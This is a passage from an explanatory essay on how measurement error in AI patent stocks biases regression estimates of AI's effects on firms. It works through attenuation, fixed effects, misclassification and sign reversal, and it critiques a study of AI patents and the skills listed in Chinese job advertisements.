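(L − R²) / (1 − R²)

| Variance the controls explain (R²) | Ratio if L = 0.7 | Ratio if L = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Adding controls can make a slightly worse measure much worse. When the same controls explain 60 percent of the variance, the estimated effect is still three-quarters of the true effect with the better stock, but only a quarter with the other.

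This makes a common pattern hard to interpret. A researcher adds controls, the estimate falls from 0.07 to 0.04, and the researcher concludes that much of the apparent effect of AI was due to firm size and research spending. But if L is 0.7 and R² is 0.5, a true effect of 0.10 would produce those same two estimates even if the controls had no effect on the outcome. The coefficients on the controls would also include part of AI's effect, since firms that spend more on research tend to have more AI than their patent stocks indicate.

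Leaving out the controls isn't a solution if they affect the outcome. Some controls remove error rather than true variation. For example, controlling for a firm's total patents removes some classification errors and could raise the reliability ratio, although it would also remove some true variation if firms that patent more also have more AI.

### Comparing each firm with itself

Firm fixed effects act like a separate control for each firm. If the errors are independent from year to year, the same formula applies approximately, with R² as the share of the variation that lies between firms' averages. *Reliable Panel Regression* (Rosenberg 2026) gives the example of a variable with a reliability ratio of 0.90 and 75 percent of its variation between countries. Adding country fixed effects lowers the ratio to 0.60.

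Year fixed effects, which remove changes shared by everyone, can lower the ratio much further. Rosenberg takes the ratio for countries' income per person to be 0.97 in one dataset. Country effects absorb 70 percent of the variation and reduce the ratio to 0.90. Year effects absorb another 26 percent and reduce it to 0.25. Even though the measure is nearly perfect, most of the variation left after both sets of fixed effects is error. Chen and colleagues use firm, occupation and year fixed effects over five years, so their estimates rely on the variation in patent stocks that remains after all three.

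Griliches and Hausman, in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data*, explained why this happens. Most economic quantities change slowly. If a firm's true AI capability is nearly the same this year as last, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of it. Errors that are new each year don't cancel in this way, and the variance of their difference is twice that of a single error. For changes over a given interval, the reliability ratio is

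V(1 − r) / [V(1 − r) + U(1 − s)]

where V is the variance of the true quantity and U that of the error. The correlation between the true values at the start and end of the interval is r, and s is the same correlation for the errors.

In Bound and Krueger's data on pay, the ratio for reported earnings was 0.82 for men and 0.92 for women. For the change in reported earnings from one year to the next, it fell to 0.65 for men and 0.81 for women. The drop would have been larger if people's reporting errors had been unrelated from year to year.

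A patent stock also carries its errors forward. At the usual 15 percent depreciation rate, if a classifier wrongly flags a patent from 2018, 85 percent of that error is still in the stock in 2019 and 72 percent in 2020. Griliches and Hausman made the same point about a stock of machinery that lasts twenty years. If the errors come from the yearly investment figures, the errors in the stock have a correlation of about 0.95 from one year to the next, so changes in the stock contain much less noise than one would expect.

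The table below applies their formulas to a hypothetical five-year study in which the stock has a reliability ratio of 0.90 and true capability has a year-to-year correlation of 0.95. The errors are independent from year to year in one column and fade by 15 percent a year in the other, as mistakes in yearly patent counts would.

| Method | Ratio with new errors each year | Ratio with errors carried forward |
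|---|---|---|
| Comparing firms with each other | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Firm fixed effects | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Changes over one year | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Changes over four years | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Changes over a longer period are more reliable because true capability has had more time to change. The way researchers build patent stocks therefore prevents some of the loss of reliability, but the stocks are still less reliable when each firm is compared with itself over time.

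Fixed effects remove errors that never change, which makes the measure more reliable. These errors include a firm's steady propensity to patent and a constant gap between its patents and its AI use, as when a bank has always used somewhat more AI than its patents suggest. No one knows how much of the error in AI patent stocks is permanent and how much changes over time, so it is unclear whether fixed effects help or hurt on balance.

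They can't correct the error for a firm like the supermarket chain, which starts buying AI while its patent stock stays at zero. The measurement error then changes by the same amount as the firm's actual AI use.

### Recording AI use as yes or no

Many studies only distinguish firms that have AI patents from firms that don't. As a measure of AI use, this yes-or-no variable is wrong for some firms, an error called misclassification.

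Suppose that AI in hiring raises the share of vacancies a firm fills within a month from 50 to 60 percent, a true effect of 10 percentage points. Of 1,000 firms, 50 hold AI patents and 30 of these use AI in hiring. Of the other 950, 285 use it. (These numbers are invented, and the real share of firms that use AI in hiring is uncertain.)

| Firms | Number | Use AI in hiring | Vacancies filled within a month |
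|---|---|---|---|
| With AI patents | 50 | 30 (60%) | 56% |
| Without AI patents | 950 | 285 (30%) | 53% |

The patent holders fill 56 percent of their vacancies within a month because 60 percent of them get the extra 10 points, and 60 percent of 10 is 6. The other firms get 30 percent of 10, or 3, on top of the same 50. A comparison of the two groups therefore finds an effect of 3 points when the true effect is 10. In general,

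estimated effect = true effect × (share of patent holders using AI − share of other firms using AI)

This holds only if the errors are unrelated to the outcome, given whether a firm really uses AI. Among firms that use AI in hiring, firms with and without patents must fill vacancies equally fast on average, and the same must be true among firms that don't use it. Dennis Aigner worked out the bias for a yes-or-no variable in 1973. *Estimation of Average Treatment Effects with Misclassification* (Lewbel, 2007) shows that ignoring misclassification also attenuates estimates in much more flexible models.

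The errors in a yes-or-no variable can never be classical. A firm that uses AI can only be miscounted as a non-user, and a firm that doesn't can only be miscounted as a user, so the error always depends on the truth. The earlier formula therefore doesn't apply. In the example, 31.5 percent of firms use AI but only 5 percent hold patents. Dividing the variance of true use by the much smaller variance of patent holding gives 4.5, although a reliability ratio can't exceed 1.

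In general, the estimate equals the true effect multiplied by the average difference in true AI capability or use between firms whose recorded values are one unit apart. Among the four firms in the first example, each additional patent was associated with 0.5 more units of capability on average. Here, firms with patents are 30 percentage points more likely to use AI.

A measure can therefore classify most firms correctly and still give a poor estimate of the effect. Patent holding correctly indicates whether a firm uses AI for 695 of the 1,000 firms (30 users with patents and 665 non-users without), but comparing firms by patent holding recovers only 30 percent of the effect. If 570 of the 950 firms without patents used AI, both groups would use it at a rate of 60 percent. Both would fill 56 percent of their vacancies within a month, and the estimated effect would be zero even though AI was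 improving hiring at 600 firms.

The estimated effect could move toward zero as vendors sell AI to more firms. If the share of patent holders using AI stayed at 60 percent while the share of other firms using it rose from 30 to 45 and then 60 percent, the estimate would fall from 3 points to 1.5 and then to zero. Someone comparing studies from different years might conclude that AI had stopped helping, even though its effect on each firm using it had not changed.

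Controls have the same drawback here as before. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 firms are large, and large firms are more likely than the others to hold AI patents and to use AI.

| Firms | Patent holders using AI | Other firms using AI | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 285 of 950 (30%) | 3.0 points |
| 100 large | 26 of 40 (65%) | 33 of 60 (55%) | 1.0 point |
| 900 small | 4 of 10 (40%) | 252 of 890 (28%) | 1.2 points |

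Firm size accounted for much of the link between patents and use, so a study that controls for size finds an effect of about 1 point instead of 3. If size also affects how quickly firms fill vacancies, the researcher still needs the control, even though it makes patents a weaker measure of use.

With firm fixed effects, the estimate depends on which firms *start* using AI during the study. Suppose that 12 percent of firms that get their first AI patent also start using AI in hiring, compared with 10 percent of the remaining firms. Because the difference is only 2 percentage points, a true effect of 10 points would appear as 0.2 points. Even a study of thousands of firms probably could not distinguish that from zero.

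### Significance tests and null results

A statistically significant estimate is one too far from zero to be a likely result of chance. Attenuation multiplies the true effect by a fraction, so it doesn't create false discoveries when the true effect is zero. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, measurement error is not a serious problem in that case for regressions with a single explanatory variable. If the errors are unrelated to everything else and the controls are measured without error, a significant estimate is good evidence of a real effect in the same direction.

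However, the mismatch makes real effects much harder to detect. Suppose that among firms with the same AI use, the share of vacancies filled within a month has a standard deviation of 20 points. With correct records of AI use at the 1,000 firms, a study would almost always detect the 10-point effect. With patents instead, the expected estimate is 3 points, and its standard error, which measures how much the estimate varies by chance, is also about 3. The study would then find a significant effect only about one time in six. An 80 percent chance of finding one would require about 7,800 firms, compared with about 150 if the study used correct records.

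A typical study of this kind would report an effect of 3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −3 to 9. Readers might wrongly conclude that AI makes little difference to hiring and that an effect as large as 10 points is unlikely. With 10,000 firms, the interval would narrow to between about 1 and 5 points, so the result would be statistically significant but even more misleading about the size of the effect. In Rosenberg's simulations of studies with fixed effects and imperfect measures, 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect only 4.8 percent of the time.

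Correcting for the error gives a better estimate but doesn't make an insignificant one significant. If the researcher knew that the estimate was 30 percent of the true effect, dividing by 0.3 would raise it from 3 to 10, but the interval would widen to about −10 to 30, which still includes zero. *How measurement error affects inference in linear regression* (Meijer, Oczkowski and Wansbeek, 2021) proves that, for one explanatory variable with normally distributed errors of a known size, the t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) is highest with perfect data, lower if the researcher ignores the errors, and lower still after a correction. A barely significant result may therefore become insignificant after the correction.

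A statistically significant estimate from a noisy measure can overstate the true effect. Attenuation pulls the average estimate across many studies toward zero, but a single estimate can be well above that average. Suppose the true effect is 5 points and attenuation reduces the average estimate to 1.5. With a standard error of about 3, an estimate must be nearly 6 points to be significant, so every significant positive estimate would be too large. Readers who see only the significant results could therefore overestimate the effect.

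A null result with fixed effects is especially hard to interpret. Rosenberg reexamined a 2020 study by Cornell, Knutsen and Teorell of whether countries with better bureaucracies grow faster. Comparing countries gave a significant coefficient of 0.184. Adding country and year fixed effects lowered it to 0.153, which was no longer significant, and the three considered this result more credible. But the fixed effects absorbed 77.5 percent of the variation in the measure of bureaucratic quality. If that measure had a reliability ratio of 0.85, the ratio with fixed effects would be only 0.33, and the corrected coefficient would be 0.458. If the original ratio were 0.95, the corrected coefficient would be about 0.20. The null result is therefore compatible with an effect at least as large as the 0.184 found by comparing countries.

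Attenuation does not explain every disappointing estimate, though. Of the six cases that Rosenberg lists, this is the only one in which allowing for measurement error overturned a null result. In two others, adding fixed effects changed the coefficient's sign, which classical errors cannot do. In a study of whether governments that rely on oil and other natural resources become more authoritarian, the coefficient shrank to 24 percent of its original size, but Rosenberg estimates that the measure still had a reliability ratio of at least 0.67, so error alone could not have shrunk the coefficient that far.

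He bases his lower limit on how steadily a variable moves within each country. If errors are new each year, they make the variable jump around, so one that moves smoothly can't contain much error. This check is too lenient for an AI patent stock, because the formula carries 85 percent of each year's stock, including its errors, into the next. The stock would move smoothly even if the yearly patent counts had nothing to do with the firm's use of AI.

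## When can the estimate be too large or have the wrong sign?

Because random errors shrink estimates, researchers often call a result from an imperfect measure conservative, meaning the true effect is at least as large. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, report that about half of the original research articles in leading epidemiology journals mention measurement error as a possible limitation, but few investigate how it affects the results. These researchers seem to rely instead on rules of thumb that are often wrong, such as the rule that measurement error biases estimates toward zero.

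AI patents often violate the assumptions behind this rule, so a study can overstate the effect of AI or even find a benefit where AI does harm.

### What one patent stands for

The formula for attenuation assumes that one more unit of AI adds one patent to the stock on average. Suppose firms patent only half of their AI inventions, and each invention lets a recruiter make one more hire a year. Each patent then stands for two inventions, so it would be associated with two more hires a year instead of one.

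Random errors pull this figure back down. Let c be the number of patents that each unit of true AI adds on average, so that the recorded stock is

x = c x* + u

The estimated slope then approaches the true slope multiplied by

c Var(x*) / (c² Var(x*) + Var(u))

If c is 0.5, the variance of true AI is 1 and the variance of the error is 0.05, the multiplier is 0.5 / 0.3, or 1.67. The estimate is two-thirds too large even though the errors are random. The variance of the error would have to be 0.25, five times as large, for the multiplier to fall to 1.

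Whether 1.67 hires is an overestimate depends on the unit of AI capability. If the unit is one invention, the true effect is 1 hire and the estimate is too high. But AI capability has no natural unit, and a researcher could define one unit as the amount of AI that goes with one more patent. The true effect of that unit is 2 hires, so the estimate is too low. For a typical difference between firms (one standard deviation), the estimate is 91 percent of the true effect. Bias "toward zero" therefore has a clear meaning only if the estimate and the true effect are in the same units. The choice of units doesn't change the estimate's sign or statistical significance.

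Taking logarithms doesn't solve the problem. If firms with 10 percent more AI have only 5 percent more AI patents, c is again 0.5. Redefining the unit no longer helps, because percentage differences are the same in any unit. A study that treated 1 percent more patents as 1 percent more AI could overstate the effect by a factor of up to two.

*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) applies the same formula to records of chatbot conversations, which some economists use to judge how exposed each occupation is to AI. The mix of occupations among chatbot users differs from that of the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude and 52 percent of those from businesses, but only 3.4 percent of American employment. When Yin and Ogut ran the same regression with ten sets of conversation data, the estimated effect on employment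 after 2022 varied by a factor of 1.9, and switching from Claude's consumer data to its business data reversed the sign.

If both measures rise with true exposure, a difference in scale can't explain the reversal, because it only multiplies the estimate by a positive number. The measures' errors are probably related to other things that affect employment. The study covers occupations, but researchers could run the same test on firms by switching between competing definitions of an AI patent.

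### When inventing AI has effects of its own

*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of how researchers measure AI in organizations, classifies patent studies as covering firms that develop AI "by construction". Developing AI can change a firm in ways that using it does not. Suppose that

outcome = g × invention + k × use + everything else

and that patents measure invention perfectly. If m is the amount by which AI use rises with each additional patent, a regression of the outcome on patents alone gives

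g + k m

For example, suppose each patented AI invention raises a firm's employment by 2 percent, because the firm hires engineers and sells new products. Suppose also that each AI tool the firm uses lowers employment by 5 percent, and that firms use 0.2 more tools for each additional patent. The regression then gives 0.02 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1 percent more employment per patent. A researcher who treated patents as a sign of AI use would conclude that using AI raises employment, when it lowers it.

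Correcting for attenuation would make this worse. If the researcher knew that each patent stood for 0.2 tools and divided by 0.2, they would get 5 percent more employment per tool, exactly the opposite of the true effect. Economists call this omitted-variable bias, because the regression leaves out AI use and the patent coefficient includes part of its effect. A better patent classifier would not help, since patents in this example already measure invention perfectly.

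In the study by Ahmadi and colleagues, patenting AI appeared to lower market risk and adopting AI appeared to raise it, so an estimate that uses patents to measure adoption may have the wrong sign.

Another possible case is *Understanding the Relationship Between Firms' AI Technology Innovation and Consumer Complaints* (2026), which finds that AI patents increase complaints about large American companies, especially when the inventions are products. Overturning the result would require replacing about 60 percent of the cases with ones that show no effect. But customers complain about what a company sells them, so the result provides little evidence about companies that use AI only in their offices.

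Invention could also distort a study of hiring. A firm that develops AI has to recruit specialists who are hard to find, so its vacancies may stay open longer on average even if AI screening speeds up the rest of its hiring.

### When patents partly measure something else

Well-managed firms may file more AI patents than their AI work would justify, and they may also recruit better for reasons unrelated to AI. The estimated effect of AI would then include some of the benefits of good management.

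Suppose a patent stock has a variance of 100, of which 50 comes from true AI capability, 25 from differences in management and 25 from random error. A firm whose management is one standard deviation better than average has 5 more patents and makes 2 more hires per recruiter, whatever its AI capability. This adds 5 × 2 = 10 to the covariance between patents and hires, and dividing by 100 gives

estimated effect = 0.5 × true effect + 0.10

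| True effect of one unit of AI | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.10 |
| −0.10 | 0.05 |

The same errors shrink the estimate when the true effect is large, inflate it when the true effect is small, and make a slightly harmful effect look beneficial. If the true effect is 0.10 and the estimate is 0.15, correcting the estimate for a reliability ratio of 0.5 would give 0.30, three times the true effect.

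Some evidence suggests that the same traits lead firms both to patent and to use AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that listed companies with more accumulated R&D spending per employee were more likely to adopt OpenAI's products for businesses, even compared with others of similar size and revenue in the same industry. This remained true when technology companies and those with high R&D spending were excluded. Since R&D also produces patents, an estimate of AI's benefits that does not control for R&D could include the benefits of research in general. A similar problem affects measures of AI use. *From the firm- to the application-level* cites a study of 11 countries in which AI users were more productive than other firms, but largely because they also had other assets that complement AI.

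Good management is harder to control for than R&D spending. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that managerial quality or strategic foresight could lead a firm both to invest in AI and to hire in more sophisticated ways, so they also use an instrumental variable based on patent examiners' leniency. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) uses firm fixed effects and controls for everything that affects a whole sector in a given year, but cautions that these do not account for changes within individual firms.

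Incomplete patent records can cause the same kind of error. *The Use and Misuse of Patent Data* (Lerner and Seru, 2022) warns that missing recent patents and citations, combined with changes in who is inventing, create errors that vary with firms' characteristics, and that popular adjustments may not remove them. Young AI companies, for example, may have filed most of their patent applications too recently to appear in the data. If these companies are also growing fastest, a study could underestimate AI's effect on growth or even find a negative one.

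### When firms without patents use more AI

In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, 60 percent of patent holders used AI in hiring, and AI raised the share of vacancies filled within a month by 10 percentage points. If 68 percent of the other firms used AI, the estimated effect would be 10 × (0.60 − 0.68) = −0.8 points. AI would appear to slow hiring slightly, even though it helped every firm that used it.

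This is unlikely in the economy as a whole, because patent holders tend to be large and in industries that use a lot of AI. It could happen in a narrower study, such as one that compares camera makers, which hold many patents, with retailers that buy software to screen thousands of job applicants a month.

The estimate could also be negative with firm fixed effects if many inventing firms were already using AI before the study began. If 12 percent of firms that get their first AI patent also start using AI in hiring, compared with 20 percent of other firms, the estimate is again −0.8 points.

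Estimates can also be too large when a study divides firms into several levels of AI use. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, for example, scores each company from 1 to 5 and estimates a separate effect for each level above the lowest. Van Smeden and colleagues point out that with more than two categories, even classification errors unrelated to the outcome can push some estimated effects away from zero. Suppose light use of AI does nothing for hiring, while heavy use raises the share of filled vacancies by 10 percentage points. If a quarter of the firms recorded as light users are really heavy users, light use will appear to raise the share by 2.5 points.

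The examples so far assume that AI users with patents and AI users without them hire equally well. *On the Estimation of Treatment Effects with Endogenous Misreporting* (Nguimkeu, Denteh and Tchernis, 2017) shows that the estimate can have the wrong sign when an assumption of this kind fails. Its main example is American food assistance, which 20 to 50 percent of recipients fail to report in surveys. If overweight recipients are more likely to report it, the program could appear to increase obesity even if it reduces obesity. Patents also reveal only some AI users. If those firms have the largest recruiting budgets, AI could appear to speed up hiring even if it slows hiring down.

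An instrumental variable, a common remedy for attenuation, can make the estimate too large. Suppose a subsidy leads 100 firms to start using AI in hiring, but only ten of them also obtain AI patents. If a researcher uses the subsidy as an instrument for patents, the regression divides the total improvement at all 100 firms by ten, so the estimate is ten times the true effect. Nguimkeu and colleagues give the general rule that, when data miss some users at random but never count a non-user as a user, the estimate equals the true effect divided by the share of users that the data record.

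### How error in a control creates a false effect

Inaccurate controls can make AI appear to have an effect even if the AI measure is perfect. Suppose R&D spending raises sales and also leads to AI patents, but AI has no effect on sales. Controlling for R&D should bring the coefficient on AI patents to zero. But if the R&D figures are inaccurate, the control removes only part of the effect of R&D, and the coefficient on AI patents includes some of the rest.

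Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression when independent variables*, work out the size of this false effect. Let the true values of R&D and AI each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of r. If h is the effect of R&D, and w and v are the variances of the errors in measuring R&D and AI, the coefficient on AI approaches

h r w / [(1 + w)(1 + v) − r²]

as long as the two errors are unrelated. With h = 1, r = 0.6, a reliability ratio of 0.8 for R&D (w = 0.25) and a perfect measure of AI (v = 0), the coefficient is 0.17. AI appears to have about a sixth of the effect of R&D, although it has none. If the AI measure had a reliability ratio of only 0.5, the coefficient would fall to 0.07. Improving the measure of AI but not the controls can therefore make the false effect larger.

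More data don't help. In one set of Brunner and Austin's simulations, both variables had a reliability ratio of 0.9, and the control explained half the variation in the outcome. The test should have falsely detected an effect of the other variable 5 percent of the time. It did so 31 percent of the time with 250 observations and 83 percent of the time with 1,000. These figures are for a correlation of 0.75 between the true variables. (The results table labels the column 0.4, but the description of the simulations and the formula both point to 0.75.)

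The estimate can also have the wrong sign. In another simulation, the variable of interest had a negative effect and a correlation of 0.9 with the control, which had a reliability ratio of 0.5. When the negative effect was less than about three-quarters the size of the control's effect, the estimate tended to be positive, often significantly so.

Something similar may have happened in early evaluations of Head Start, the American preschool program. These evaluations suggested that children in its summer-only version did worse on tests than children who did not take part, even after controlling for family background. Critics argued that the background data were inaccurate, so the control had not removed the full effect of the children's disadvantages. Later analyses that allowed for this error ruled out any harm.

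*Measurement error, fixed effects, and false positives in accounting research* (Jennings, Kim and colleagues, 2023) finds that large numbers of fixed effects can make such false positives more likely. *Experimenting with measurement error* (2019) repeated three classic experiments using surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology, and the results changed substantially after accounting for measurement error. It warns that ignoring this error could lead researchers to identify "new" phenomena.

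### Why a significant result does not mean the true effect is larger

When a measure is noisy, a modest effect reaches statistical significance only if chance makes the estimate unusually large. Because noise makes significance harder to reach, a researcher who reaches it anyway may conclude that the true effect must be even larger. Eric Loken and Andrew Gelman criticized this reasoning in *Measurement error and the replication crisis*, a 2017 article in *Science*. In an interview about the article, Gelman (2017) called it a fallacy to assume that whatever "does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger".

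In the earlier example, the true effect is 5 points and the average estimate is 1.5. About 8 percent of studies would get a significant result, and about one in 11 of those results would be negative. The significant positive estimates would average about 7.2 points. A researcher who got 7.2 points and divided by 0.3 to correct for attenuation would report 24 points, almost five times the true effect.

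With 100 times as many firms, the standard error would fall from 3 to 0.3. Nearly all the estimates would be significant, and most would lie between about 1 and 2 points, far below the true value.

Loken and Gelman also reported simulations of small samples in which most significant estimates from noisy data were larger than the estimates from perfect data. Replication Index's *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (2023) disputes this, arguing that Loken and Gelman confused measurement error with the chance variation of a small sample. In its simulation of 10,000 studies of 50 people each, the noisy measure usually gave the smaller estimate, even among significant results. But it agrees that researchers who find a significant relationship can't conclude that the true one is stronger. The dispute is about what inflates the estimates, which matters little to someone deciding whether to believe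 a study of AI patents.

### When the estimate really is conservative

Patent data sometimes lead researchers to underestimate an effect. Roach and Cohen (2012), in *Lens or Prism?*, concluded that researchers who use patent citations to measure what firms learn from public research can substantially underestimate how much that research helps firms innovate.

With AI patents, the conservative reading is most plausible when a study compares direct competitors of similar size and asks only whether AI has an effect and in which direction. The outcome should also be something that inventing AI is unlikely to change directly. For electronics companies, the rate of hiring warehouse workers would be a better choice than the rate of hiring engineers. The controls need to be accurate, and the estimate should be precise enough that the researcher would have reported it whatever it showed.

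To check for some of these problems, researchers can add the firm's other patents to the regression. If those have the same effect as AI patents, the AI patent stock is probably measuring invention in general. Researchers can also survey some of the firms about their AI use and see whether the errors in the patent measure are related to firm size, profits or hiring. If the errors are related to hiring even among firms with the same AI use, researchers studying hiring can't assume that their estimate is too low.

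Another check is to repeat the analysis with a more accurate set of AI patents. If attenuation is the main problem, the estimate should grow. Alderucci and colleagues' productivity results with their strict set of patents fit this pattern, but their results for sales per worker fit it less well. Jennings and colleagues recommend comparing several measures and several sets of fixed effects.

A study that measures AI capability separately from patents can check its result by dropping all firms with AI patents. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) used this check when testing whether AI capability raises productivity more in fields that are readier for AI. It measured readiness by counting AI patents, so firms strong in AI could have raised the measured readiness of their own fields. The result held without the firms that had applied for AI patents, so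 it didn't depend on them. A study that measures AI only by patents can't use this check, because every remaining firm would have a stock of zero.

For a yes-or-no measure of AI, *Estimating Linear Regressions with Mismeasured, Possibly Endogenous, Binary Explanatory Variables* (Frazis and Loewenstein) shows how to calculate limits on the effect of misclassification under fairly weak assumptions, and how to test whether an instrumental-variable estimate is compatible with those limits. If the estimate is incompatible, at least one of the researcher's assumptions is wrong, and the researcher has no basis for calling the estimate conservative.

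## What does a study of AI patents and job advertisements show?

Chen and colleagues use AI patent stocks to study hiring at Chinese firms. They find that firms with larger stocks list more skills in their job advertisements and describe them more clearly. They acknowledge that the stock does not capture firms that buy AI to use in hiring, but argue that this probably makes their estimates too small.

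The study examined whether AI helps employers identify and describe what they need from workers. Job titles change more slowly than the work they describe. Of the occupations in both the 2018 and 2022 versions of O*NET, the main American database of occupations, 46 percent had some change in their tasks. An employer that advertises for a "software developer" without listing current skills may therefore attract the wrong people.

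### How the study counts skills

Chen and colleagues used about 14 million job advertisements posted from 2018 to 2022 by publicly listed firms and their subsidiaries. The advertisements come from Zhaopin, 51job and Liepin, three large Chinese recruitment sites that cater mainly to white-collar workers.

A program splits each advertisement into sentences and discards those that don't describe skills, such as those that state a required degree. A language model then compares each remaining sentence with the 13,939 skills in ESCO, a list that the European Commission maintains, and assigns up to five skills with a similar meaning. A requirement for experience publishing in international journals can therefore count as demand for English and academic writing, which a keyword search would miss. Chen and colleagues had few real examples to train the model on, so they used DeepSeek-V3.1, another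 language model, to write sample sentences for every skill. They name two measures of the matching model's accuracy but report no scores. Random mistakes at this stage would make the estimates less precise but not bias them, because skills are the outcome variable.

The next step is to match each job title to the closest O*NET occupation and divide the skills into two groups. A skill is "aligned" if its description is close in meaning to one of the tasks O*NET listed for that occupation in 2018, and "non-aligned" otherwise. For an accountant, preparing financial statements would probably be aligned, and training image-recognition models would not.

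Chen and colleagues then group together all the advertisements that one firm posted for one occupation in one year. This gives about 450,000 groups, or cells, for which they estimate

log(1 + skills) = β × AI patent stock + controls + firm, occupation and year fixed effects

They identify the AI patent applications in the stock by classification codes for machine learning, neural networks, computer vision and language processing.

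### A small coefficient and a large standard deviation

| Version of the estimate | Aligned skills | Non-aligned skills |
|---|---|---|
| 15% depreciation | 0.0002 (5% level) | 0.0002 (1% level) |
| 20% depreciation | 0.0002 (10% level) | 0.0003 (1% level) |
| 30% depreciation | 0.0002 (10% level) | 0.0003 (5% level) |
| With an instrumental variable | 0.0003 (5% level) | 0.0004 (5% level) |

The brackets give the significance level that each estimate meets, with 1 percent the strictest. At 20 or 30 percent depreciation, the result for aligned skills is no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level.

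A coefficient of 0.0002 means that one more AI patent application is associated with about 0.02 percent more listed skills. Chen and colleagues multiply this by 150, the standard deviation of the stock, to get 3 percent. For a firm whose stock rises by five, the increase would be 0.1 percent. Because the coefficient is rounded, the unrounded value could imply anything from 2.3 to 3.8 percent per standard deviation, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty.

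The estimate also stays between 0.0002 and 0.0003 when Chen and colleagues vary how similar a skill and a task must be to count as aligned, control for the average length of advertisements, allow each occupation its own yearly changes, or replace the O*NET occupations with European ones.

They are also reassured that adding firm fixed effects leaves the estimate unchanged, but the figures are odd. For aligned skills, the regression explains 44.6 percent of the variation both with and without firm fixed effects. Adding four controls (assets, profitability, debt and R&D) raises this to 50.6 percent. Taken literally, this means that firms have almost no lasting differences in how many skills they list, yet yearly changes in four accounting figures matter a great deal. The regressions may be mislabeled, with firm fixed effects added only when the controls were. If so, the unchanged estimate doesn't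 show that firm fixed effects make no difference.

### More skills or more advertisements?

In the paper's formula, the number of skills in a cell is the total across all its advertisements. Suppose a firm posts 10 advertisements for programmers, each with five aligned skills, and posts 20 identical ones the next year. The total rises from 50 to 100, although each advertisement still lists five. A firm that starts patenting AI is often growing, as Alderucci and colleagues found in the United States, so it may well be posting more vacancies. A 3 percent increase in advertisements would be enough to produce the main result.

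Controlling for the average length of advertisements doesn't solve this problem, because the number of advertisements can change while their length stays the same. The control for assets helps only to the extent that hiring follows a firm's size.

However, the paper's averages are hard to reconcile with its formula. The 14 million advertisements fall into 450,000 cells, or about 31 per cell. Chen and colleagues report an average of 12.4 aligned skills per cell, which would be only 0.4 per advertisement, although the median advertisement lists ten skills of both kinds. The standard deviation of 8.7 is also surprisingly small for totals, since some cells contain a single advertisement and others hundreds. Both figures would make more sense if the skills were averaged per advertisement. If Chen and colleagues did use averages, hiring more people would not by itself raise the count. They could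 settle the matter by repeating the analysis with the number of advertisements as a control.

### Clearer wording and skills ahead of the standards

Chen and colleagues propose that AI could change what firms ask for by helping them describe existing jobs more precisely and by helping them notice new needs early.

The study tests for precision by measuring how similar a firm's advertisements for the same occupation are within a year, and how often they contain vague phrases such as "familiar with" or "some knowledge of". Firms with larger AI patent stocks had more uniform advertisements and fewer vague phrases. The drop in vague phrases is some evidence against the idea that these firms simply posted more advertisements, since more text would normally contain more such phrases. But uniform wording is an uncertain sign of understanding, because a personnel department that pasted the same text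 into every advertisement would also score very high on similarity.

To test for foresight, Chen and colleagues look for skills that did not match an occupation's tasks in the 2018 standards but did in the 2022 versions. Firms with larger AI patent stocks listed more of these skills, which the researchers take as a sign that AI helps firms anticipate change. A simpler explanation is that firms developing AI need people who can work with new technology and advertise for them before the standards include those skills, whether or not their personnel staff use AI to predict change.

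The size of these effects is unclear because the patent stock seems to be on different scales in different tables. The coefficient for text similarity is 0.0801. If the unit were one patent, as in the main results, an increase of one standard deviation, or 150 patents, would raise similarity by 12, but the measure can't exceed 1. Chen and colleagues describe the effect as 8 percentage points per standard deviation, which is correct only if the unit is one standard deviation.

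For the early skills, they do the opposite, multiplying a coefficient of 0.0080 by 150 to report 1.2 more such skills per cell. But the same table has a coefficient of 0.0085 for these skills as a share of all non-aligned skills, and multiplying that by 150 gives an impossible increase of more than 100 percentage points. If the whole table is in standard deviations, the increase is only 0.008 skills per cell, which would hardly matter in practice.

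The text-similarity analysis covers exactly as many cells as the main results, even though similarity cannot be measured in a cell with only one advertisement. Either every firm posted at least two advertisements for every occupation in every year, or Chen and colleagues filled in the missing values in a way they do not describe.

### Does buying software make the estimate too small?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with many computer vision patents may not use AI in hiring, and that a firm that buys AI software for its personnel department may have no patents. They write that this "likely attenuates our estimates", in which case the true effect of using AI in hiring is larger than 3 percent.

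If screening software leads firms to list more skills, purchases by firms without patents would lower the estimate. But attenuation also requires a firm's use of AI in hiring to rise when its patents do, and the study has no data on that use.

The weaker this link is, the larger the effect of using AI in hiring would have to be to explain the result. If 150 more patents made a firm 20 percentage points more likely to use AI in hiring, the effect of using it would be 0.03 / 0.20 = 0.15 in logarithms, or about 16 percent more skills. If they made it 5 points more likely, the effect would be 0.6, or about 82 percent more skills. If they made it only 1 point more likely, firms that used AI would have to list about 20 times as many skills. A weaker link therefore makes it less plausible that AI in hiring explains the result.

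Attenuation also requires that patents be related to advertisements only through the use of AI in hiring. But inventing AI changes the jobs a firm needs to fill. A carmaker that begins developing driver-assistance systems will want software developers who also know computer vision, radar and safety testing. Its advertisements for developers will list more skills even if recruiters write them without AI. Occupation fixed effects do not remove this difference, because they remove only what developers' jobs have in common across firms and years.

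The errors must also be unrelated to anything else that affects advertisements, but a firm with plenty of cash may both file extra patents and hire experienced recruiters who write fuller job descriptions. China also began withdrawing local payments for patents during the study period, which changed firms' reasons to file. The controls for profits, debt and R&D may capture some of this, but only as accurately as firms' accounts record it.

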